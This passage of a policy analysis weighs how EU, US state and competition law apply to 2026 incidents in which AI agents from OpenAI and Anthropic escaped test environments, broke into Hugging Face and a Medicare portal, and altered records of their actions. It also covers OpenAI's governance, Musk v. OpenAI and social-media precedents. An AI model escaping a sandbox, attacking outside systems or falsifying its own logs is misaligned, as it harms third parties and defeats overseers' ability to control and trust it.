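The definitions support this defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models in research or development before their release, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. OpenAI being a business does not change this, because Recital 25, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, extends the exclusion to "product-oriented" testing (Future of Life Institute online edition). Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that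 it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape during development as putting it into service.

Article 2(8)'s exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this exception probably doesn't help the Commission in Anthropic's cases. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation, intended to gather data. Although Claude was on the live internet, Anthropic thought it was running a simulation.

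An unnamed Commission official made a different argument, telling Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and according to Euronews the incident affected customers in the EU.

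The comparison is sensible as policy, since a company that accidentally released a virus could not excuse the resulting epidemic as research. But the Act's wording only partly supports it. The definition of systemic risk, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, includes an "impact on the Union market". The exemption, however, ends when a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, and an escape is neither in the ordinary sense.

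The Commission has better material elsewhere in the text:

- Article 55 requires companies to deal with risks from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use.
- Recital 114 calls for evaluation and adversarial testing "in particular prior to" a model's first release. If nothing before release counted, this duty would make little sense.
- The Commission's 2025 guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run, and the code of practice that both companies signed likewise covers development before release.
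- Recital 97 excuses some models that companies use only internally, but not those with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

Each of these has a weakness. "Development" could mean the past development of a model that is now on sale. The guidelines and the code can't extend a law. Recital 97 concerns models built into a company's products or systems, so it applies more naturally to agents that OpenAI's staff use in their daily work than to a hacking test. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, argues that the Act applies once a company deploys a system internally or people use its outputs in the EU. But it accepts that experiments before any deployment fall outside the Act.

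The two readings can be partly reconciled if the Commission examines a company's risk management rather than how it conducted the test. Both companies already sold systemic-risk models in Europe, and Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that theory, the break-in is evidence of a poor risk-management system, and the Commission doesn't have to show that an escaped agent was a product. This seems to be its best argument, but it would still have to connect the failure to a model that the Act covers, and a court could reasonably rule either way.

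The exemption may also apply to some agents and not others, because it protects only tests done before a model's release. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack alongside the unreleased model. If OpenAI was selling Sol in Europe by then, it has a weaker claim to the exemption for Sol's agents than for the unreleased model's. The same question arises for each of Anthropic's models, and the companies can settle it by producing release dates and test logs.

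Article 55's duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, after the break-ins. The companies could argue that a fine for conduct in July would be retroactive, since EU law forbids a heavier penalty than the one in force at the time of the offence. The Commission might reply that the poor risk management continued into August. The retroactivity argument would not apply to a fine for a misleading answer given in November.

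### How large the fine could be

Developers of general-purpose models face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The 7% figure in some reports applies to other offences, such as using AI in ways that the Act bans.

Turnover means the revenue a company booked in the preceding financial year. AI companies prefer to publicise annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. The two figures are very different when a company is growing fast. Press reports put OpenAI's booked revenue for 2025 at about $13.1 billion and Anthropic's at about $4.5 billion. By late September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters had put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July.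 The 2026 figures come from unnamed sources.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Booked revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 3% of booked revenue | $393 million | $135 million |
| Annualised revenue, 2026 | $70 billion | $65 billion |
| 3% of annualised revenue | $2.1 billion | $1.95 billion |
| How far the second figure overstates the first | 5 times | 14 times |

But a fine in 2026 is very unlikely. If the Commission decides in 2027, the preceding year will be 2026, and the ceiling will be much higher. OpenAI ended 2025 with annualised revenue of about $20 billion. If it books $45 billion in 2026, halfway between that rate and $70 billion, the ceiling becomes

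0.03 × $45 billion = $1.35 billion.

The Commission thus has no financial reason to hurry. It also has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

These are the maximum fines, and regulators usually fine companies much less. An order to withdraw a model from Europe could cost OpenAI more than the fine.

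### How earlier European cases went

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country, then restored it on 28 April after adding an age check, clearer privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training.

The Garante obtained useful changes within 29 days by restricting the service, but the penalty took far longer. In December 2024 it announced a fine of €15 million, mainly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI said the sum was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue over the relevant period and appealed. In March 2026, three years after the restriction, a court in Rome annulled the fine.

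**Grok's sexualised images.** Around New Year 2026, people used xAI's Grok to undress women and children in photographs on X, Musk's social network. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. In February, Irish and British data protection regulators opened inquiries, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices.

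By mid-January, before any of these regulators had reached a decision, xAI had limited image generation to paying users and announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes. The public outcry and temporary blocks on Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia may partly explain these changes. Even after these changes, Reuters journalists obtained sexualised images from Grok in most of their tests in early February.

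The EU made a more durable change by amending the AI Act to ban systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Regulators no longer have to rely on a law written for social networks to address the problem.

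The European Commission opened its main case against X on 18 December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms. It sent preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025. It found that X had misled users by selling the blue check marks once used to show that an account was verified, kept an inadequate public record of its advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to data. The Commission decided these simpler charges first and left its questions about illegal content and disinformation for later. X appealed the fine.

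The first fine therefore took 718 days. A case against OpenAI that opened on 1 January 2027 and moved at the same pace would produce a fine in December 2028. The case might well take longer, because the AI Office would first have to win the argument about testing, whereas nobody disputed that the Digital Services Act applied to X.

The X case also strained relations with the United States. American officials condemned the fine as an attack on an American company, and later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. Bloomberg expects proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase tension with Trump. That tension might persuade the Commission to delay or to settle for commitments, although Trump's own regulators are asking the companies about the same incidents.

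In both the Italian and the Grok cases, companies changed their products when they faced a loss of access or a scandal, well before any penalty. The equivalent under the AI Act is an interim measure. To impose one, the Commission would have to show an apparent infringement and an urgent risk, and the dispute about the exemption makes the infringement harder to show. The threat of a distant fine would put less pressure on OpenAI, but the requests for information have already obliged it to account for its conduct, and it can be punished for falsifying that account.

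### State laws on frontier AI

Several American states have written narrower laws for the same companies. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

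Europe's argument about release mostly doesn't apply to that last duty, because a large developer's framework must explain how it manages the risk of a model getting around oversight inside the company. Bonta could therefore ask whether OpenAI followed its framework in July, even though the model had not been released.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

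| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What officials can obtain | Documents, answers and access to the model | Summaries of internal risk assessments; incident reports | Safety framework and incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
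| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois has its own frontier AI law, SB 315, which appears to add independent audits to this approach. Audits would help because a state that receives only a company's summary has little means of checking it. None of these state laws gives officials a power like the Commission's right to examine model weights, though attorneys general can use their general subpoena powers.

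The penalties are tiny for the largest companies. OpenAI took in $1 million of revenue about every 40 minutes in 2025. A violation of SB 53 would matter more as evidence in a larger case, or because customers and investors noticed it, than for the penalty itself.

SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts if it subverts the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Act defines catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face altered records of their actions, so OpenAI might have had to report the attack under the deception test. The Medicare portal access probably wouldn't qualify under either test.

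The best-known allegation of a breach came in February 2026, before the break-ins, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it had complied. The dispute shows a weakness of letting companies write the rules they must follow, since a company can use ambiguous wording in its framework as a defence. No court has found a breach of SB 53.

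The federal government has tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. The order can't override a state law such as SB 53. Only Congress or a court can, and Congress has not done so.

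## Competition and corporate-structure inquiries, and the Microsoft case

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, lets officials investigate how a developer treats its rivals and whether it gained or kept market power unlawfully. Market power, roughly the ability to charge more or offer less than competitors would normally allow, is legal in itself. Under Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, a monopolist breaks the law only if it won or protected its position by shutting out rivals, rather than through a better product or good luck. Section 1 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade.

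Most complaints about AI developers have little to do with either rule. OpenAI's agents would have done the same damage to Hugging Face if OpenAI had 2% of the market, and a developer of any size can be careful or reckless. Competition may add to the danger, since a developer that fears its rivals has less reason to spend another month testing. Safety and competition law do overlap a little, because safety is part of a product's quality. A dominant company that shut out a safer rival would be harming customers in a way competition law recognises.

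### The case against Microsoft

The FTC began investigating Microsoft in 1990. Microsoft charged many PC makers a fee for every computer they shipped, including those without its operating system, so a maker that installed a rival's system paid twice. The commissioners split 2–2 on whether to act, and in 1993 the Justice Department took over. In July 1994 Microsoft agreed to a consent decree that ended these fees. The decree also stopped Microsoft from forcing PC makers to take another product to get Windows, but let it develop "integrated products".

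That exception soon became important. Netscape's Navigator was the leading web browser, and Microsoft feared that programmers would write software for Navigator instead of Windows, which would make it easier for customers to switch operating systems. Microsoft therefore required PC makers to take its own browser, Internet Explorer, along with Windows 95. The Justice Department accused Microsoft of breaking the decree, but an appeals court disagreed in June 1998.

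By then the Justice Department and 20 states had filed a much broader suit, alleging that Microsoft was using the bundling and restrictive contracts to protect its Windows monopoly.

Microsoft said it had combined the two products because customers benefited, but its own emails made this hard to believe. One employee wrote in 1997 that it would be very hard to gain browser users "on the merits of IE 4 alone" and using the operating system would matter more. Jim Allchin, a senior executive, had argued that Microsoft needed to "leverage Windows more". The government also played video of its interview with Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief executive, who disputed the meaning of ordinary words and often said he did not remember emails he had sent.

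Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled against Microsoft, and in June 2000 he ordered it to split into two companies, one for Windows and the other for its remaining products. A year later, seven appeals judges unanimously

- upheld the main finding, that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its Windows monopoly;
- overturned the finding that it had tried to monopolise browsers;
- sent back the question of whether the bundling was illegal in itself;
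- cancelled the break-up, partly because Jackson had not held a proper hearing on it;
- removed Jackson from the case for talking privately to reporters.

The judges required proof only that Microsoft's conduct could reasonably have contributed to preserving its monopoly. They did not require proof that Netscape would have weakened Windows without that conduct, because nobody could know that and Microsoft was responsible for the uncertainty. But they wanted clearer evidence of cause and effect before a court broke up a company.

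### The settlement and its oversight

The Justice Department, under a new administration, stopped seeking a break-up and settled in November 2001. Nine states joined the settlement, and nine others sought tougher terms. A new judge approved most of the settlement a year later. Microsoft could still include Internet Explorer in Windows, but it had to let PC makers hide the browser and could no longer punish them for promoting rival software. It also had to disclose technical information that other companies' programs needed to work with Windows.

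A committee of three software experts monitored Microsoft's compliance with the settlement. The government side chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two picked the third. The committee could read Microsoft's source code and interview its staff, at Microsoft's expense. The settlement barred anyone from using the committee's findings as evidence in enforcement proceedings, a restriction similar to the one on crash investigators' conclusions. The technical documents Microsoft had to produce were so poor that the court repeatedly extended the oversight, which ended in May 2011, about 21 years after the FTC's first inquiry.

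The European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million in 2004 for bundling its media player with Windows and withholding technical information from makers of rival server software. Later fines for disobeying the Commission's decisions brought the total to about €2.2 billion. They included a €561 million fine in 2013 for failing to offer some 15 million users a promised choice of browsers.

### Did the case make room for Google?

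People often credit the case with allowing Google to grow. In the early 2000s, Internet Explorer had over 90% of browser use, so most people reached Google through Microsoft's software. A less cautious Microsoft could have made Google inconvenient to reach. In 2007, Google complained to the officials overseeing the settlement that Windows Vista hampered Google's desktop search program, and Microsoft agreed to change Vista. Gates said in 2019 that, without the distraction of the case, people would be using Windows Mobile instead of Google's Android. He has a reason to blame the government for a failed product, but he was in a good position to know what distracted him.

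There is also good evidence against the claim. Google opened in September 1998, before the trial began, and grew mainly because its results were better. Microsoft was slow to see search as a business worth competing in, and relied on other companies' search technology until about 2005. The settlement contained no rules about search engines, and the suit did not prevent the collapse of Netscape, the company at its centre.

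The case probably made Microsoft more hesitant to use Windows against Google, which may have helped Google slightly. The claim that Google could not have succeeded without the case is much weaker.

In 2024 a federal judge, relying heavily on the Microsoft ruling, found that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search. In 2025 the judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, including AI companies, as Jody Godoy of Reuters reported.

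### Competition inquiries into AI

The orders the FTC sent to five companies in January 2024 led to a staff report a year later. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had put more than $20 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic, and the start-ups had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud computing. The staff warned that these partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, make it expensive for the two start-ups to change cloud provider, and give the investors sensitive information about competing models. The report didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Ferguson, then one of five commissioners, dissented from part of it.

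Britain's competition authority also looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and decided in March 2025 that Microsoft did not control OpenAI enough for the merger rules to apply. By 2026 Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI and had rights to its intellectual property until 2032, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral.

A case like the one against Microsoft would be hard to bring against OpenAI or Anthropic today. Judge Jackson found that Windows had over 95% of its market. By contrast, Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted at least five frontier labs and said their models overtook one another every week.

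Competition inquiries are better aimed at the things every developer needs. Godoy reported that Gail Slater, who then headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in 2025 that it was legitimate to investigate conduct that shuts rivals out of "key inputs and distribution channels". In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Meta had unfairly kept rival chatbots off WhatsApp. This resembles the browser case, since Meta owns both a chatbot and the service through which people might reach rival chatbots.

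Slater also argued that competition between developers is the best protection against ideological bias in their models. Competition might well give users a choice of political slants, but it wouldn't stop an agent from getting out of a test environment.

### Can developers agree to slow down?

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 proposed that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, says developers might limit the computing power used in training, the design of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Competitors who agree to produce less usually violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, and a court could see an agreement to improve products more slowly as much the same thing.

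Courts judge such agreements in two ways. An agreement with no purpose except to restrict competition is illegal *per se*, which means that the court doesn't consider justifications for it. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. A joint safety project in which each developer still sets its own schedule would probably come under the rule of reason.

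The developers' greatest difficulty is a 1978 Supreme Court ruling against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A developer that defended a joint slowdown by saying the race was too dangerous would be making a similar argument.

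| What developers do | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| One company delays its own model | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| They share details of how an agent escaped | Low risk, if they leave out prices and release plans |
| They test each other's models, and each decides when to release | Probably lawful under the rule of reason |
| They agree that nobody will train a larger model before June | High risk, and possibly illegal *per se* |
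| Congress makes them all wait 90 days | Lawful, because they are obeying a statute |

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering some safety conversations. Ferguson said, in a personal capacity, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He worries that the rules would keep new competitors out while the exemption would let existing companies cooperate. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

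Other officials are less hostile to cooperation but see no need for an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now runs it, pointed to a 2014 statement in which the agencies said companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. The statement covers much of what developers would want to tell each other about a break-in, but it doesn't settle whether they may agree on a pace of development.

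Woodward was considering an update to the 2014 statement. He said on 17 September that no lab had asked his office for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption.

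The developers disagree about whether they need an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that none was necessary and that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). He gave no details of the work. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller developer, objected that the leading labs could end up setting the rules for everyone else.

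A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. Most of the unnamed experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought that letters or other guidance would be useful. Such guidance seems sensible for shared testing but would do less for an agreed slowdown, because it binds neither the courts nor private plaintiffs.

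### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four private plaintiffs who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. They allege that the companies agreed, mostly on the day of Amodei's essay, to slow down, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for rules, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

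The plaintiffs first have to prove an agreement. Altman publicly agreed with Amodei that developers "need to pace the frontier", but his specific promise that day was to admit outside evaluators, which doesn't limit what OpenAI produces. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement by senior staff at several labs that competitive pressure was too strong for any one company to slow down alone. That shows a shared wish to slow down, but it also suggests that no deal existed at the time. The three companies' discussions during their weeks of safety work would be much better evidence, and the plaintiffs could ask for records of them in discovery.

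They would also have to show that subscribers lost something. A small loss could still be expensive, because successful antitrust plaintiffs recover three times their damages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slowdown cost 30 million subscribers $1 a month for six months. The companies would owe

30,000,000 × $1 × 6 × 3 = $540 million.

European law has a similar rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, thinks developers could discuss common safety standards if they don't hinder new competitors. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The fine shows that the Commission will punish an agreement to hold back technology even if the agreement doesn't concern prices. Unlike the carmakers, who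 held back a technology that would have benefited the public, AI developers would say they were holding back a dangerous one.

A law would avoid most of this trouble, because developers can obey a statute without agreeing on anything with one another. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei wrote in his second essay that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Ferguson's objection to regulations that keep out new competitors would still apply, but developers would not need an exemption.

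### Who controls OpenAI?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity. It added a profit-making arm in 2019, and in December 2024 it announced a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. Charity law requires a non-profit's assets to keep serving its stated purpose, and state attorneys general enforce that law. Delaware's attorney general had authority because OpenAI is incorporated there, and California's because the company's headquarters and many of its assets are there.

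The advocacy group Public Citizen had asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's non-profit status in January 2024. A coalition of Californian charities later petitioned him, and in April 2025 former OpenAI employees and academics asked both states to stop the conversion. Meta also asked Bonta to block it. The charities wanted to protect charitable money and the former employees were worried about safety, while Meta presumably welcomed any obstacle to a competitor.

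In May 2025 OpenAI said the non-profit would keep control after all. The two attorneys general allowed a revised plan that October, in which the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. Their main conditions were that

- the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them;
- on safety and security questions, the directors consider only OpenAI's mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests;
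- a safety committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model;
- the attorneys general receive notice of significant changes in governance.

This inquiry led to a lasting change in who can stop a release, which few other investigations of AI developers have done. OpenAI wanted the attorneys general not to object to its restructuring, so they didn't need to show that the company had hurt anyone.

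The conditions have weaknesses, though. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The foundation also owns part of the business. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) puts its original stake at $130 billion, about 26% of the company, and OpenAI's value in May 2026 at $852 billion. If the foundation still held 26%, a 1% fall in that value would have cost it

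0.26 × $8.52 billion = $2.2 billion.

The directors may still be willing to stop a dangerous model, but doing so would be expensive for their own charity. The power to block a release also does little to control an internal test. Bonta could usefully ask whether the safety committee heard about the warning signs in June 2026 and what it did about them.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024. He claimed they "stole a charity" by building a business on it. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he asked the court to remove both men, undo the restructuring and make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its non-profit arm. OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself and was trying to damage a competitor.

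On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took about 90 minutes to decide that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* explains. He said he did not understand what was happening until 2023, but the jury found that he had known about the conduct as early as 2021.

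The headline on Musk's response is accurate because OpenAI won without the court deciding whether its leaders had betrayed the charity. Musk said he would appeal. His separate claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law in raising money was still undecided in May, according to SFist.

The deadline that applied to Musk wouldn't stop Bonta, because California gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust. Bonta would have to explain why he was challenging a restructuring he had allowed, but he could act if OpenAI broke the conditions of that restructuring.

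The trial also made public hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and notes, including Brockman's diaries. The suit failed, while the attorneys general's inquiry changed the company. But the attorneys general had negotiated largely in private, so the public learned more about OpenAI's founding from the suit.

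## Whether the earlier cases are a good guide

Many people who want officials to investigate AI developers now argue from what happened with social media. In 2023 Senator Blumenthal said at a hearing on AI that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media", as Tech Policy Press recalls. Spencer Cox, Utah's Republican governor, told Semafor that politicians had made a mistake in trusting the social media companies. Concerned Women for America's *History Doesn’t Repeat, But It Often Rhymes* likens chatbots to social media and asks that policymakers have "the freedom to investigate the risks". The argument has three premises:

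1. Officials looked into social media too late to prevent much of the harm.
2. AI resembles social media in the ways that matter.
3. Official scrutiny changes how companies behave.

Advocates focus on the first two and tend to take the third for granted. They also mostly want new laws, which is a bigger request than an investigation. Some prominent critics of new AI laws have little reason to oppose an investigation. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that new technology sets off a cycle of wonder, fear and bad legislation that protects incumbents. But he wants courts to keep applying general law on fraud and negligence case by case, which requires someone to gather the facts. *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, says the government should start by identifying specific harms, and an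 investigation is one way to do that.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) disagree with Dickinson about old laws. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, they say they think the United States has built up a "regulatory debt" by stretching statutes written for other industries. Investigations under existing law should help settle the disagreement by showing which conduct the old statutes reach.

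### Did officials look too late?

Lawmakers and regulators examined Facebook's privacy practices fairly early. Its chief technology officer, Bret Taylor, testified about them to a Senate committee in July 2010, when the company was six years old and had about 500 million users. The FTC had Facebook under an order by 2012. The outside assessors later missed the Cambridge Analytica problem, and starting sooner would not have fixed that failure.

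The premise is much stronger for mental health. Facebook opened to American colleges a few at a time from 2004, which created a natural experiment. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students whose colleges already had Facebook with students still waiting for it, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by roughly a fifth as much as losing a job does. They published the study in 2022 but used surveys from the 2000s, so somebody could have done it more than a decade earlier. It covers college students and an early version of Facebook, so it may be weak evidence about a 13-year-old on Instagram. Semafor notes that some of the research on children and technology is still contested.

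ITIF doubts that acting earlier would have produced a better online world, because people disagree about what that would be. Some wanted platforms to remove more content and others less. This is a good objection to the claim that Congress should have legislated in 2006, but a weaker one to finding out what the companies knew, because both camps could have used the facts.

Each side also picks precedents that, in hindsight, support its view. L.A. Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), a column by Michael Hiltzik, lists cases in which regulation came long after the damage. Doctors had identified black lung in coal miners by the mid-19th century, for example, but federal limits on coal dust arrived in 1969. Dickinson lists novels, comic books, radio and video games, which frightened people and mostly turned out fine. Estimating how often alarm is justified would require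 listing every technology that alarmed people and counting how many did serious damage, which neither Hiltzik nor Dickinson does.

Investigating a false alarm usually does less harm than legislating on one, but it can still do damage. In 1954 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on whether comic books caused juvenile delinquency. Congress passed no law, but publishers adopted a strict code of self-censorship. Several went out of business, though television and trouble with distributors also hurt them. Decades later the researcher Carol Tilley found that the critics' main witness, a psychiatrist, had distorted his evidence.

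### How alike are they?

*AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) makes the fullest recent case that AI chatbots resemble social media, and draws three parallels between them. Belli co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team.

Outsiders depend on AI companies for access, as they do on social media companies. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed a public monitoring tool in 2024. Chatbots are even harder to study from outside because only the user and the company can see a conversation. Both kinds of company also raise privacy concerns, and chatbot users often disclose directly that they are ill or lonely, which a social network has to infer. Both also benefit from keeping people engaged.

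The 2025 article *Generative AI as Digital Media* groups chatbots with search engines and social networks as one kind of medium. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024) compares generative AI with social media feature by feature and finds the analogy imperfect but useful.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks the comparison with social media "distorts more than it sharpens". In Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children*, he writes that most people on social media scroll through what others have made, while a chatbot does nothing until the user has an idea. Hinduja (2026), in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, points out that thirty years of child-safety policy has focused on strangers and bullies, whereas a chatbot user isn't talking to another person. He makes an exception for companion apps.

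Hinduja is right about the difference, but that difference makes an investigation of the company easier to justify. If a stranger grooms a child on Instagram, Meta can fairly say that the stranger is mainly to blame, but no stranger is involved when ChatGPT writes the harmful message. Hinduja's own survey found that nearly half of teenage chatbot users had at least one harmful experience, though his very broad definition of harm includes misinformation.

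Belli's article contains a better reason for doubting the parallel. People stayed on Facebook because their friends were there. A user can leave ChatGPT for Claude without losing touch with friends, so competition might discipline chatbot makers more than it did Facebook. But some users become attached to a particular model, and in 2025 enough of them complained about losing one that OpenAI brought it back.

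None of these parallels fits the agent break-ins, since Facebook's software never broke into another company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer precedent. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the computers on the internet. It copied itself out of control, he could not stop it, and within a day it had compromised 5% to 10% of those computers. A court convicted him under the federal hacking law, and an appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage.

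Bommasani and colleagues stress that the flaws the worm exposed remained after the conviction, and that the chance to build security into the internet's foundations passed. But within weeks of the worm, the government funded a centre to coordinate responses to such emergencies, and other countries copied it. Because the punishment fixed none of the flaws, the case is a better precedent for accident investigation than for prosecution.

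The same authors use tobacco and oil companies to show what happens when an industry controls the evidence about its own risks. They say that they are not attributing those companies' motives to AI developers.

### The cases side by side

The start dates below are judgement calls, because "first prominent evidence" depends on what one counts as prominent.

| Case | First prominent public evidence | First compulsory demand | Outcome | Months from evidence to outcome | Main source of the evidence |
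|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's browser | August 1996, Netscape's complaint | September 1996 | Settlement, November 2001 | 63 | Microsoft's own emails |
| Facebook and Cambridge Analytica | December 2015, a newspaper report | Date not public; FTC inquiry opened March 2018 | $5 billion settlement, July 2019 | 43 | Journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee |
| Instagram and children | September 2021, Haugen's documents | Date not public; states' inquiry opened November 2021 | Settlement, August 2026 | 59 | Haugen, then discovery |
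| ChatGPT and its users | August 2025, the Raine lawsuit | September 2025, FTC study orders | None yet | 15 so far | Families' transcripts |
| Agent break-ins | July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI | August 2026, Alabama's subpoena | None yet | 4 so far | The victim, the developer and invited reviewers |

The FTC issued its demand for documents on 14 October, 85 days (about 12 weeks) after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. The Instagram case took 59 months, but that is the time to a settlement, so it is not comparable with the 12 weeks to the FTC's demand. Officials were just as quick to start in 2021, when the states opened their Instagram inquiry about nine weeks after the press began publishing Haugen's documents.

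Nearly all of the delay came after the states opened the inquiry. They took 23 months to sue and another 34 to settle. If the agent cases follow the same timeline, they will end in June 2031.

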